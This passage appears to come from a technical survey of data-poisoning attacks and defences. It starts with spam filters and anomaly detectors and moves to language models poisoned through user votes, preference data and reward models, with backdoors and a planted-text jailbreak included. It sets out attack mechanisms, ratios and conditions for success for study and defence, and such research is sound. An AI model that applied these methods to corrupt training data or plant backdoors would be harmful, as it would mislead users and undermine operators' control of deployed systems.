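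Suppose the training set has 5,000 good emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a colleague's surname appears in 20 of the good ones and none of the spam. If 101 attack emails containing the surname are added to the spam, it appears in 2.0% of spam and 0.4% of good mail, and its spam score rises from 0 to 0.83. If the attack emails also contain a common word such as "meeting", which starts in 10% of good mail and 1% of spam, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore does most of its damage by raising the scores of rarer words, which are often the ones that identify a genuine message.

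In the experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 others (about 1%) made the spam filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The attack emails contained 90,000 common words taken from online discussion groups. Nelson and colleagues call the resulting filter unusable because its users would have to search through the blocked mail for real messages.

The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so an operator who checked message length would almost certainly notice them. The test also used an archive of old emails in a laboratory, and SpamBayes counts words rather than using a neural network.

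The same study tried to block one chosen email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guessed some of its words and put them in 300 spam messages, which joined an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the verdict on 60% of the 20 target emails. (Nelson and colleagues give the 300 messages as 16% of the training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He reports at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His post describes countermeasures and is good evidence that attackers consider this worth trying, but he doesn't reveal whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through.

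False reports can matter even when they are a tiny share of the total. Suppose a filter retrains on 100,000 clicks, and honest users have marked one mailshot as spam 30 times and as "not spam" twice. If the spammer uses 200 accounts to click "not spam" on it, the poisoning ratio is about 0.2%, but 87% of the labels on that mailshot are now "not spam". An operator who looks only at the overall ratio would miss this. Votes on a chatbot's answers, covered in the next section, have a similar weakness.

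### Dragging a moving average

Some detectors learn what is normal without any labels. A simple kind keeps a running average of recent data, its centre, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further from the centre than a fixed radius $r$. Each accepted point $x$ then moves the centre $c$ a little:

$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Here $n$ is roughly the number of recent points that the average reflects. The detector tracks drift because its centre moves with the data. An attacker can also use the data to move the centre, aiming to make the detector accept a harmful point that now lies outside the radius.

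The attacker does best by placing each point right at the edge, at distance $r$ from the current centre in the direction of the harmful point. Anything further out raises an alarm, and anything closer has less pull. Suppose a share $f$ of the points is hostile and the good points average zero. The hostile points pull the centre outwards with a force proportional to $fr$, and the good points pull it back in proportion to $(1-f)c$. The centre settles where the two balance:

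$$fr = (1-f)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{f}{1-f}\,r$$

The detector then accepts points up to $c + r$ from where the centre began.

| Hostile share | Centre settles at | Furthest point accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11r | 1.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r | 1.33r |
| 40% | 0.67r | 1.67r |
| 50% | 1.00r | 2.00r |

An attacker with 10% of the traffic therefore gains very little, however long the attack lasts. At 50%, the centre reaches a distance of $r$ from the good data. With any larger share, the detector starts to reject normal points as anomalies, so nothing pulls the centre back and the attacker can move it anywhere.

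Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit for a detector of this type. Their theorem also shows that, with 10% hostile points, the centre moves 59% of the way to its limit after $n$ points and 93% after $3n$. If the attacker then stops, honest data reverse the shift at a similar pace, leaving 37% of it after another $n$ points.

The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting every good point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and drop it later in their paper. Without it, the 50% threshold above is safe only if the good data are bunched tightly around zero. Suppose instead that half the good points lie at $-0.8r$ and half at $+0.8r$. With 20% hostile points, the formula puts the centre at $0.25r$. But once the centre passes $0.2r$, the points at $-0.8r$ are more than $r$ away, so the detector rejects them and they stop pulling the centre back.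 The centre ends up at $1.3r$, about five times as far as the formula predicts.

Kloft and Laskov also show that a detector is easier to poison if it discards old data. An attacker who controls all the incoming data can move the centre of a detector with a fixed memory of 1,000 points by three radii using 3,000 points. If the detector starts with 1,000 points and never discards any, the attacker needs about 19,000, because each new point counts for less as the history grows. A long memory therefore protects the detector, but it also makes it slow to follow genuine drift. Kloft and Laskov report that their experiments, which used recordings of real web traffic and real attacks, closely match the theory.

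A more complicated detector proved easier to mislead. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that monitors traffic volumes across a network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the data usually vary most, and treats variation in any other direction as suspicious. An attacker who controls one point in the network can send junk traffic of varying volume along the route they plan to attack. When the operator retrains the detector, it learns that traffic on this route normally varies a lot, and it may miss a real flood of traffic the following week.

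The researchers simulated this with data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. It missed about 8% when junk raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% for a week, and 24% when the increase was 10%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%.

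A patient attacker gains more against the network detector than against the moving average. In the moving-average example, the attacker's share of the data is fixed, so the pull of the good data eventually stops them. Against the network detector, the attacker adds more poisoned data each week. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because one measures how far a centre moves and the other how often an attack gets through. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same team, evaluates poisoning of this kind of detector and develops a defence.

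### Misleading a correction for label shift

Classifiers that adapt without labels are open to similar interference. The label shift correction described at the start estimates the share of spam from the fraction of mail that the filter flags, and anyone who can send mail can change that fraction.

The filter that catches 90% of spam and flags 5% of good mail will flag 22% of all mail when 20% is spam. If an attacker then sends as many bland messages as everyone else's mail combined, and the filter flags none of them, the flagged fraction halves to 11%, and the formula estimates a spam share of $(0.11-0.05)/0.85$, or 7%. Using that estimate, the operator lowers every spam score, and an email that used to score 75% drops to 48% and may reach the inbox. The attack works without changing any labels or parameters, because the correction assumes that good mail looks the way it always did, and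 the bland messages look different.

The attacker has to send a lot of mail for this to work. If they supply only a tenth of the traffic, the estimate falls to 17% and the same email still scores 72%.

A model that retrains on its own confident predictions has a different weakness. If a malware detector classifies a malicious app as harmless with high confidence, it adds the app to its training set with that label. An attacker who finds one such app can submit variants of it, and each retraining then reinforces the mistake. Results from Minnei and colleagues suggest that this way of learning is fragile even without an attacker.

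### Steering which cases people label

In active learning, people check the labels, but an attacker who can't influence the labels may still be able to influence which cases receive them.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 emails a day and pays people to label the 100 that its filter is least certain about. An attacker sends 200 of that day's emails, written so that the filter is less certain about them than about any others. All 100 labels then go to the attacker's emails, so the poisoning ratio of the next update is 2% when measured in the traffic and 100% when measured in the new labels. Even if every label is correct, the labeling budget is used up, and nobody looks at a new kind of fraud that arrived the same day.

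The variable threshold used for streams has the same problem. In the earlier example, the threshold starts at 80% confidence and falls by 1% of its value after each email that goes to a person. If an attacker sends 45 emails that the model classifies with 51% confidence, the threshold drops below 51%. Until it recovers, a genuine email at 60% confidence no longer goes to a person, as it would have before the attack.

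An attacker can also try to keep malware from being selected for labeling. Uncertainty sampling missed the ransomware family Mecor because the detector misclassified it with high confidence. Nothing suggests that Mecor's makers planned this, but an attacker who can test malware against the detector could look for samples that it misclassifies in the same way.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor when every label is correct, by influencing which examples reach the annotators. If the attacker sends harmless emails that all contain an unusual phrase, annotators will correctly label them as good mail. A filter retrained on them may learn that the phrase is a sign of good mail, and the attacker can later add it to spam.

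The selection rules themselves expose active learning to these attacks, but the arithmetic does not predict how often they would succeed against a real service, where the attacker has to guess which inputs the model is uncertain about. The random sample recommended earlier for finding confident mistakes would also help here, because the attacker's share of that sample is only as large as their share of the traffic.

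### When a small change in labels causes a collapse

An attacker who can edit labels directly has much more power. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how much in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. A "teacher" function supplies correct labels, and a "student" model learns from them in small batches. The attacker intercepts each batch and shifts its labels part of the way towards those of a target function:

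$$y_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-a)\,y_{\text{correct}} + a\,y_{\text{target}}$$

The attacker chooses $a$ for each batch, balancing how closely the student follows the target against a cost $C$ for altering labels. A low $C$ means a strong attack. For a linear model and very large batches, the student settles at a point between the correct function and the target, and the fraction of the way it has moved is

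$$d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

The student's output changes smoothly with the strength of the attack, but its accuracy doesn't. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the attacker's target is the negative of the correct function. The student's output is then $1-2d$ times the correct one. At $C = 1.1$ the output is only about 5% of its correct size, but its sign is always right, so accuracy is 100%. At $C = 0.9$ the sign is always wrong and accuracy is zero. An operator who monitors only accuracy would see nothing wrong until it collapsed.

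The batch size matters as well. If the attacker applies the same $a$ to a whole batch of $P$ examples and plans only one step ahead, the average student moves by

$$d = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{P}{P+2}\,C}$$

At $C = 1$ this is 0.75 for batches of one, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.50 for very large ones. Small batches let the attacker tailor $a$ to each example, while in a large batch one value has to suit them all. An attacker who adjusts every label separately gets 0.75 at any batch size, so bigger batches would not protect against them. Limiting the attacker's share of the batch protects the operator more. If the attacker can alter only 10% of a large batch and doesn't compensate for the rest, $d$ falls to 0.09.

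The analysis also measures the value of watching the model, which is the main advantage that repeated updates give. An attacker who fixed $a$ in advance did worst. One who looked at the student before each update and planned a single step ahead did nearly as well as an imaginary attacker who knew all the future data. (The researchers could make that last comparison only for the simplest models.)

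Margiotta and colleagues then attacked image classifiers that distinguished two handwritten digits, or cats from dogs. Two of the classifiers were large pretrained networks in which only the last layer was learning. Every classifier's accuracy dropped suddenly beyond some attack strength. However, these laboratory experiments gave the attacker far more control than a spammer with a few hundred accounts has. The attacker knew the model and could alter every label, the learner had no defences, and the data source didn't drift.

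### Preparing a collapse in advance

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to get past operators who monitor accuracy so they can stop a gradual attack partway. The attack first makes the model fragile while leaving its accuracy nearly the same, then causes the damage with a single trigger batch.

The idea rests on how one training step affects the rest of the model's work. With step size $\beta$, a step on a batch $B$ changes the loss on a separate set of validation data by approximately

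$$-\beta\;\nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla L_{B}$$

The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so their product is positive and learning from one batch reduces the loss on other data too. During the quiet phase, the attacker alters the training data so that the product becomes strongly negative for the trigger batch. An update that improves the model on that batch then makes it worse at everything else. The trigger batch can consist of ordinary, unaltered examples.

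Pang and colleagues simulated poisoning attacks with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their most dramatic result comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. The attacker in that simulation altered those changes directly, whereas in their simulation of ordinary online learning, the attacker could only alter the training images, and only slightly.

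| Attack | Accuracy before trigger | Accuracy after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no quiet phase | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated, with quiet phase | 82.1% | 27.7% |
| Images only, every image in each batch altered | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Images only, 10% of each batch altered | 81.4% | 75.1% |

The fall from 82% to 28% is therefore a poor guide to what someone who only uploads data can do. With 10% of the images, the most effective version caused a drop of about 6 points and a simpler one about 2. Even these drops require the attacker to follow the model's parameters at each step, which users of a commercial service normally can't do.

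The study also shows that a poisoning ratio depends on its denominator. The quiet phase of the federated attack lasted two passes through the data, after 40 clean passes. Poisoning every batch in that phase gives a ratio of 100% when measured over those two passes, but 4.8% when measured over all 42.

### One poisoned task among many

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers a much weaker attacker, who can't see the model and knows nothing about the data for earlier or later tasks. The attacker supplies the data for just one task in a sequence, as a contractor might, and only degrades the images, for example by blurring them, while leaving the labels correct.

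The researchers divided CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, into a first task of 50 classes and five more of 10 each. The network learned them in order without keeping any old examples, using a method called Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in its old answers. They poisoned the fourth task in two ways. One degraded all ten classes. The other degraded only five, as bait, so that the network might learn to tell degraded images from clear ones instead of learning what was in them. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after all six tasks. (The two poisoned figures for earlier tasks are calculated from the other columns.)

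| Fourth task | Earlier tasks | Fourth task | Later tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.6% | 61.7% | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| All ten classes degraded | 17.3% | 45.5% | 68.6% | 39.1% |
| Five classes degraded | 23.5% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 39.9% |

When the same researchers trained a network on all 100 classes at once, degrading the same ten lowered overall accuracy by 10.7 points, slightly more than the 9.7 points lost when a network learned the classes in sequence. But nearly all of the 10.7-point loss was in the ten poisoned classes. With sequential learning, the attack also lowered accuracy on classes the attacker never touched. It worsened catastrophic forgetting, because nothing in the poisoned task helped the network retain those classes.

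Operators normally test an updated model on data held back from each new task, but this check doesn't catch this attack. If the whole task is poisoned, the test images are degraded too, and a network that has learned from degraded images does reasonably well on them.

When Pawlak and colleagues increased the penalty on forgetting tenfold under the bait attack, the damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. A likely reason for the rise is that the network had retained more of its performance on earlier tasks, so the attack could reduce it further.

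"Devastating" overstates some of the results. With elastic weight consolidation, another method for preventing forgetting, degrading all ten classes reduced average accuracy by only 1 point, although that method was much less accurate even without the attack. The attacker also has to poison a large part of the task. Degrading every image in half of the classes worked, but degrading 80% of those images was much less effective. The attack suits networks that keep no old examples. Replaying clean old examples brings the result closer to that of training on all the data at once, where the damage stays mostly in the poisoned classes.

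## How can an attacker poison a language model through user feedback?

A chatbot's user controls less of the training data than someone who supplies images or emails. The user writes the prompt and votes on the answer, but the model generates the answer, which is the text that training makes more or less likely. An attacker who wants the chatbot to repeat a falsehood therefore can't just submit it as an example of a good reply.

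The user can write a prompt that the model will sometimes answer with the falsehood, then give a thumbs-up when it does and a thumbs-down when it doesn't. The votes add no text that the model would not have written itself, but training on them makes the false answer more likely.

### How votes shift an answer's probability

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training a model directly on such votes. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a vote $f$, which is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, the loss is

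$$\ell = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0\,]\big), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one. At the first training step the two models are identical, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero, and the direction that reduces the loss is

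$$\frac{\beta}{4}\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The policy gradient update uses the user's vote as the reward, so an upvote makes the model more likely to give that answer and a downvote makes it less likely.

Suppose a prompt leaves the model with only two possible answers, a false one with probability $p$ and a true one with probability $1-p$, and one parameter sets $p$, as in the toy version of Tab. An upvote on the false answer pushes the parameter up in proportion to $1-p$. A downvote on the true answer also pushes it up, in proportion to $p$. The average push per vote is proportional to

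$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.02 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. At 1% the attacker almost never sees the false answer, and at 99% there is little left to change. The best prompt for an attacker is therefore one where the model gives the true and false answers about equally often.

Changing the answer to that one prompt would achieve little, because nobody else is likely to type it. But the network uses many of the same parameters for similar prompts, so the change can spread to an ordinary question on the same subject. This sharing of parameters also causes catastrophic forgetting.

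### The LLM Hypnosis experiments

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They invented an animal and tried to train the model to answer as if it were real. The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They define the poisoning ratio as poisoned examples relative to ordinary ones, but their 10% is a share of the whole set. The researchers' software built the interaction logs and assigned every vote in place of real users.

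After training with KTO, the model answered multiple-choice questions that each offered a false statement about the animal and a harmless alternative. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker's prompt also included the question a later user might ask.

| What the attacker controlled | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 5% |
| Prompt and vote | 51% |
| Prompt and vote, with the later question included | 65% |
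| Prompt, vote and the text of the answer | 97% |

The rise from 5% is large, but picking between two options at random would score 50%. So the weaker attack may have done little more than remove the model's preference for the right answer, while the stronger one created a moderate preference for the wrong answer. The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a shortened test covering many academic subjects, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack in the last row.

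The researchers also tried to plant false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the false report 80.7% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, the model still chose it 73% of the time with 1,000 poisoned examples alongside 10,000 clean ones.

Some of the reported figures don't agree. Without any poison, the model chose false news 32% of the time in the earlier version of the paper and 34% in the text of the later one, possibly because of different training runs. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 86.7% for the news attack instead of 80.7%. The paper also reports that the TinyMMLU score "remains" at about 70% after the insecure-code attack described below, which seems inconsistent with the same model's starting score of 63.2%. These discrepancies don't undermine the finding that the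 votes changed the model's choices, but small differences between the reported rates deserve little weight.

### Choosing a false answer and writing one

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. The later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore adds tests in which the model writes its own answer. GPT-4o rated each answer as poisoned or not, and the researchers checked samples of its judgments by hand.

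The invented animal and the false news almost disappeared. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its old answers. Poisoned content reached 16% of answers only when the set had 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The poster reports rates of 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, both with a large volume of data.

The attack does not seem to be limited by what training on votes can teach. Hillel and colleagues found that when the attacker could write the answers, 200 poisoned examples were enough to produce the falsehood in 93% of free-text replies. The attacker who could only vote had the same number of examples but had to influence answers to ordinary questions indirectly, through artificial prompts, which lost much of the effect.

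A multiple-choice test can exaggerate an attack. Suppose the model would answer an open question with a particular false answer 0.1% of the time and a particular true answer 10% of the time. On a test that offers only those two answers, it would pick the false one about 1% of the time. If training raises the false answer to 0.2% and cuts that true answer to 0.1%, the model would pick the false one 67% of the time on the test. A user who asks the open question would still see the false answer only twice in 1,000 replies, because the model mostly gives other true answers.

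Insecure code was an exception. The researchers rewarded the model for switching off the check on a website's security certificate, which leaves a program open to interception. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model switched off the check in 60% of the programs it wrote and chose the insecure option in 53% of the multiple-choice tests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it contradict what it has learned. That is plausible, but they don't report the corresponding rate for the unpoisoned model's programs, and the sample requests for training and testing are almost the same. The result is therefore better evidence that the model changed on one narrow kind of request than that it became careless about code in general. Even so, a coding assistant with one dangerous habit could do damage, because users have no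 reason to look for the fault in a program that works.

The later version also tries a second training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r_\theta(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\,]\big)$$

The researchers report figures of 11% for poisoned choices in multiple-choice tests and 5% in free text. They call this comparable to KTO, but the same attack reached 65% under KTO. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or a rise above the starting rate, but the effect is much weaker either way. The experiment shows that the attack can affect a second method, but it doesn't show that the choice of method makes no difference.

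*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap using DPO with an attacker who supplies whole preference pairs. The backdoor was meant to make a model express a negative view of AI, unasked, whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains a model to favor one answer over the other, which need not make the favored answer likely.

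Some preference attacks carry over to free text. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a model with 2 billion parameters that reads images and text. The attack had a high success rate on two of three tasks by the second pass through the data, and it remained effective on all three after five passes. But every pass included the poisoned examples, so this does not show that the effect would survive later updates on clean feedback.

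### Does the number or the share of poisoned votes matter?

A poisoning ratio of 10% is far more than one person's share of the feedback on a popular chatbot. In an update with a million votes, an attacker would need to supply 100,000. But if only the number of poisoned votes matters, and not their proportion, a few hundred might be enough however large the update is, and one determined user could supply them.

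Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters most. They suggest that poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, and that clean votes on other subjects don't cancel them because they push in unrelated directions. They also cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*. But an attacker who plants documents writes all the text in them, which a voter can't do.

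The evidence from the votes themselves depends on which version of the paper is correct about the false-news attack, which had a 73% success rate. The later text describes a ratio of 1:100, or 100 poisoned examples beside 10,000 clean ones, which would be strong evidence that the share of poisoned examples hardly matters. The earlier version's figures give 1,000 poisoned examples, or 9% of the set. In that case, the attack used five times as many poisoned examples as the one that reached 80.7%, at nearly the same share, and did no better. We would expect it to do better if only the number of poisoned examples mattered.

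Theoretical work also suggests that the share of poisoned data matters. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues studied how many invented preference pairs an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, report that Nika and colleagues found this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

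Yang and his co-authors analyse an attacker who reverses existing preferences instead of adding new ones. They use DPO with a simple model whose answer scores are linear in a set of features. Reversing one preference then changes the gradient of the total loss by a fixed amount, no larger than $2\beta$, whatever the model's current parameters are. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, which measures how hard the honest data pull the model away from that target, the attacker needs at least

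$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals to reach it exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pull of 10, that is at least 50. Doubling the amount of similar honest data roughly doubles the pull, which raises the minimum to about 100. A chatbot user can't reverse other people's votes, so the formula does not measure the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, but it shows why honest data that contradict the attacker make poisoning more expensive.

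*PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests for poisoned preference data, found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned examples and the effect of an attack. It also found that larger models are not inherently more resistant. If the size of the dataset stays fixed, the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, so a relation like this can't show which of the two determines the effect.

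The number of honest votes on the same question can explain why these results differ. Suppose that an attacker casts 200 votes for a false answer, and that the model ends up giving each answer in proportion to its votes. If the question is about an invented animal that nobody else asks about, the attacker has all the relevant votes, whether the update contains 10,000 votes or 10 million. If instead one honest vote in 1,000 concerns the attacker's question and supports the true answer, 10,000 honest votes include 10 such votes, and the attacker has 95% of the votes on that question. A million honest votes include 1,000 such votes, and the attacker's share drops to 17%. Obscure subjects are therefore easier targets than popular ones, as with the mailshot that few honest users had marked as spam.

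The way the operator selects training data also affects how many poisoned votes reach the model. If a service collects 10 million votes, 1,000 of them poisoned, and trains on a random 100,000, the update will include about 10 poisoned votes. With random sampling, that number depends on the attacker's share of all votes collected. The largest clean set in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments had 10,000 examples, so they don't show what a few hundred poisoned votes could do on a service with millions of users.

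### Poisoning through prompts alone

An attacker may be able to poison a model with prompts alone, without voting on answers. Some developers take prompts from users but have a reward model score the answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of attack when the attacker doesn't know which language model or reward model the system uses.

Their attack is a form of reward hacking arranged by an outsider, and it relies on the reward model's mistakes. The study's reward models were classifiers trained to recognise toxic language or positive sentiment, and such classifiers sometimes give an abusive answer a high score. The researchers used substitute models to find or construct prompts that tend to produce such answers, and put a political figure's name in each prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards the abusive answers, and the language model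 comes to associate abuse with the name.

With 1% of the prompts poisoned, the best version of the attack made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model much more toxic when a prompt contained the name. The average toxicity score was 0.254 with the name and 0.078 without it, compared with 0.074 and 0.079 for the original model. Another way of choosing the prompts raised toxicity by only 26.5% at the same poisoning ratio, so the attack's success depended heavily on the quality of the prompts, not just their number.

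Bocheng Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of the training prompts. Their estimate is based on InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, for which the average user contributed about 38 prompts to a set of 4,000 to 20,000. If a service trained on 10 million prompts, reaching 1% would take 100,000 poisoned prompts, or about as many as 2,700 average users would contribute. An attacker could automate the submissions, but that much activity would be easier to notice. The researchers' suggestion that compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever training uses people's prompts goes well beyond their experiments, which used small language models and simple reward classifiers.

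The study is still relevant to newer systems that use a model as the judge. In the video-search service described earlier, for example, the reward comes from a relevance model. If an attacker manipulates that model through queries, counting suspicious votes would not detect the attack. But the operator can change the judge or test it separately, which is harder to do with thousands of anonymous voters.

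### When is it too expensive to poison a reward?

Most studies show that a particular attack works, which reveals little about when an attack must fail. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact condition for a simplified class of reinforcement-learning problems, in which rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear in a set of features. Their attacker sees every action and can alter the reward that the learner receives for it. The cost of the attack is the total size of those alterations:

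$$C = \sum_{\text{all steps}} \lvert r - \hat r\,\rvert$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the altered one. They call a problem attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow a chosen policy nearly all the time at a cost that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds.

The attacker can afford this only by leaving the rewards for the chosen policy alone, since the learner will eventually be following it in almost every round. The alterations must make every other action look worse. For a single decision with true reward parameters $\theta$, features $\phi(a)$ for action $a$, and a chosen action $a^\dagger$, the attacker needs false parameters $\theta^\dagger$ of limited size such that

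$$\phi(a^\dagger)\cdot\theta^\dagger = \phi(a^\dagger)\cdot\theta \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(a^\dagger)\cdot\theta^\dagger > \phi(a)\cdot\theta^\dagger \;\text{ for every other } a$$

Suppose a program can show a short suggestion, which earns an average reward of 0.3, or a long one, which earns 0.6, and an attacker wants it to show the short one. If the program estimates the two rewards separately, the attacker can report a reward of 0 whenever it tries the long suggestion, and it will soon stop trying it. If the program tries the long suggestion 200 times in a million rounds, the attacker changes 0.02% of the rewards and lowers their total by $200 \times 0.6 = 120$ on average.

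Now suppose the learner assumes that reward is proportional to length and that the long suggestion is twice as long. The unaltered reward of 0.3 for the short suggestion implies 0.6 for the long one, so the attacker can't make the long one look worse without also altering the rewards for the short one. The attacker has to do this in nearly every round, so the total amount of alteration grows with the number of rounds.

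The way a learner generalises can protect it from poisoned feedback, because honest rewards for one action also count as evidence about another. In *LLM Hypnosis*, however, generalisation helped the attacker, because votes on an artificial prompt also affected the model's answers to ordinary questions.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the condition on more complicated problems, after learning approximate linear features for them. The condition distinguished the easier targets from the harder ones, but they caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original problems. The theorem does not show whether a given chatbot is safe. The attacker it considers is also much more powerful than a user, who can change only the rewards for their own conversations.

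### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a confirmed attack on a commercial language model through its users' votes. Hillel and colleagues used open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. They also tried their prompting method on GPT-5, which gave the attacker's preferred answer 43% of the time, close to the 50% that suits an attacker best. But prompting is only the first step of the attack, and they could not train GPT-5 on the votes.

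Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day of its release in March 2016, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. In some of those messages, Tay was repeating on request what a user had just typed, which requires no learning. Without evidence that users' messages changed Tay's parameters during that day, it is safer to treat the incident as a failure to control a chatbot's output than as poisoning, though people often cite it as an early case.

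Banerjee and Aarne describe a poisoning attack on a released language model that did not use feedback. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions by using the planted text. The attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter did use feedback, but the filter is a classifier rather than a language model.

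The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A successful attack could leave benchmark scores unchanged, as happened in the laboratory, and outsiders can't inspect a provider's votes or training data. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that ordinary users' votes have been used to train a major commercial model.

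## How can poisoning be limited while the model still adapts?

A defence against poisoning must still let the model learn from real changes in the data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that a learner can't adapt if it treats every new kind of data as corrupted. For example, when fraudsters start copying parcel notices, the first honest reports of fraud contradict a year of earlier labels, just as malicious reports would, so a filter that rejects any data unlike the old data would reject both.

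### When the data can't settle the question

Suppose users mark 30% of this week's parcel notices as spam, up from 2%. Fraudsters may have sent those notices. Or the notices may be as genuine as ever, and a rival delivery company has hired people to report them. Write $P_{\text{old}}$ for the old joint distribution, $\alpha$ for the share of the data that has changed, and $Q$ for the distribution of the changed part. In both cases the training data follow

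$$P_{\text{data}}(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{old}}(x,y) + \alpha\,Q(x,y)$$

If an attacker poisons the data so that it follows the same distribution $Q$ that genuine drift would have produced, any rule that uses only inputs and labels must respond the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

Hu and Duan (2026) prove a related limit in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their setting, data arrive as a sequence of tasks, and each update includes a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks by shifting the data systematically rather than adding random noise, then for some problems no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model approaches the right answer.

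Less capable attackers do leave traces. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish isolated bad examples from batches of examples that together form a coherent false pattern. An outlier filter may catch isolated examples if there are few of them, but it will miss the batches. The researchers built a drift detector on the assumption that real drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while an attack comes and goes and makes up a small part of the data. The detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent examples and signals drift when the trend in the reconstruction errors changes. To limit the effect of poison, it reduces the influence of examples with extreme losses and switches off inputs that look like noise.

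The detector was tested on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples, with either 5% to 25% of the labels flipped at random or up to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each inserted. It ranked first of six detectors on every stream under both attacks. Only the ranking is usable, because the paper defines its score as a loss of robustness but treats the highest values as the best. The attacks were also weak, because the label flips were random and the false patterns made up at most 2.5% of any stream. Neither attack was designed to look like the gradual, growing change that the detector accepts as real.

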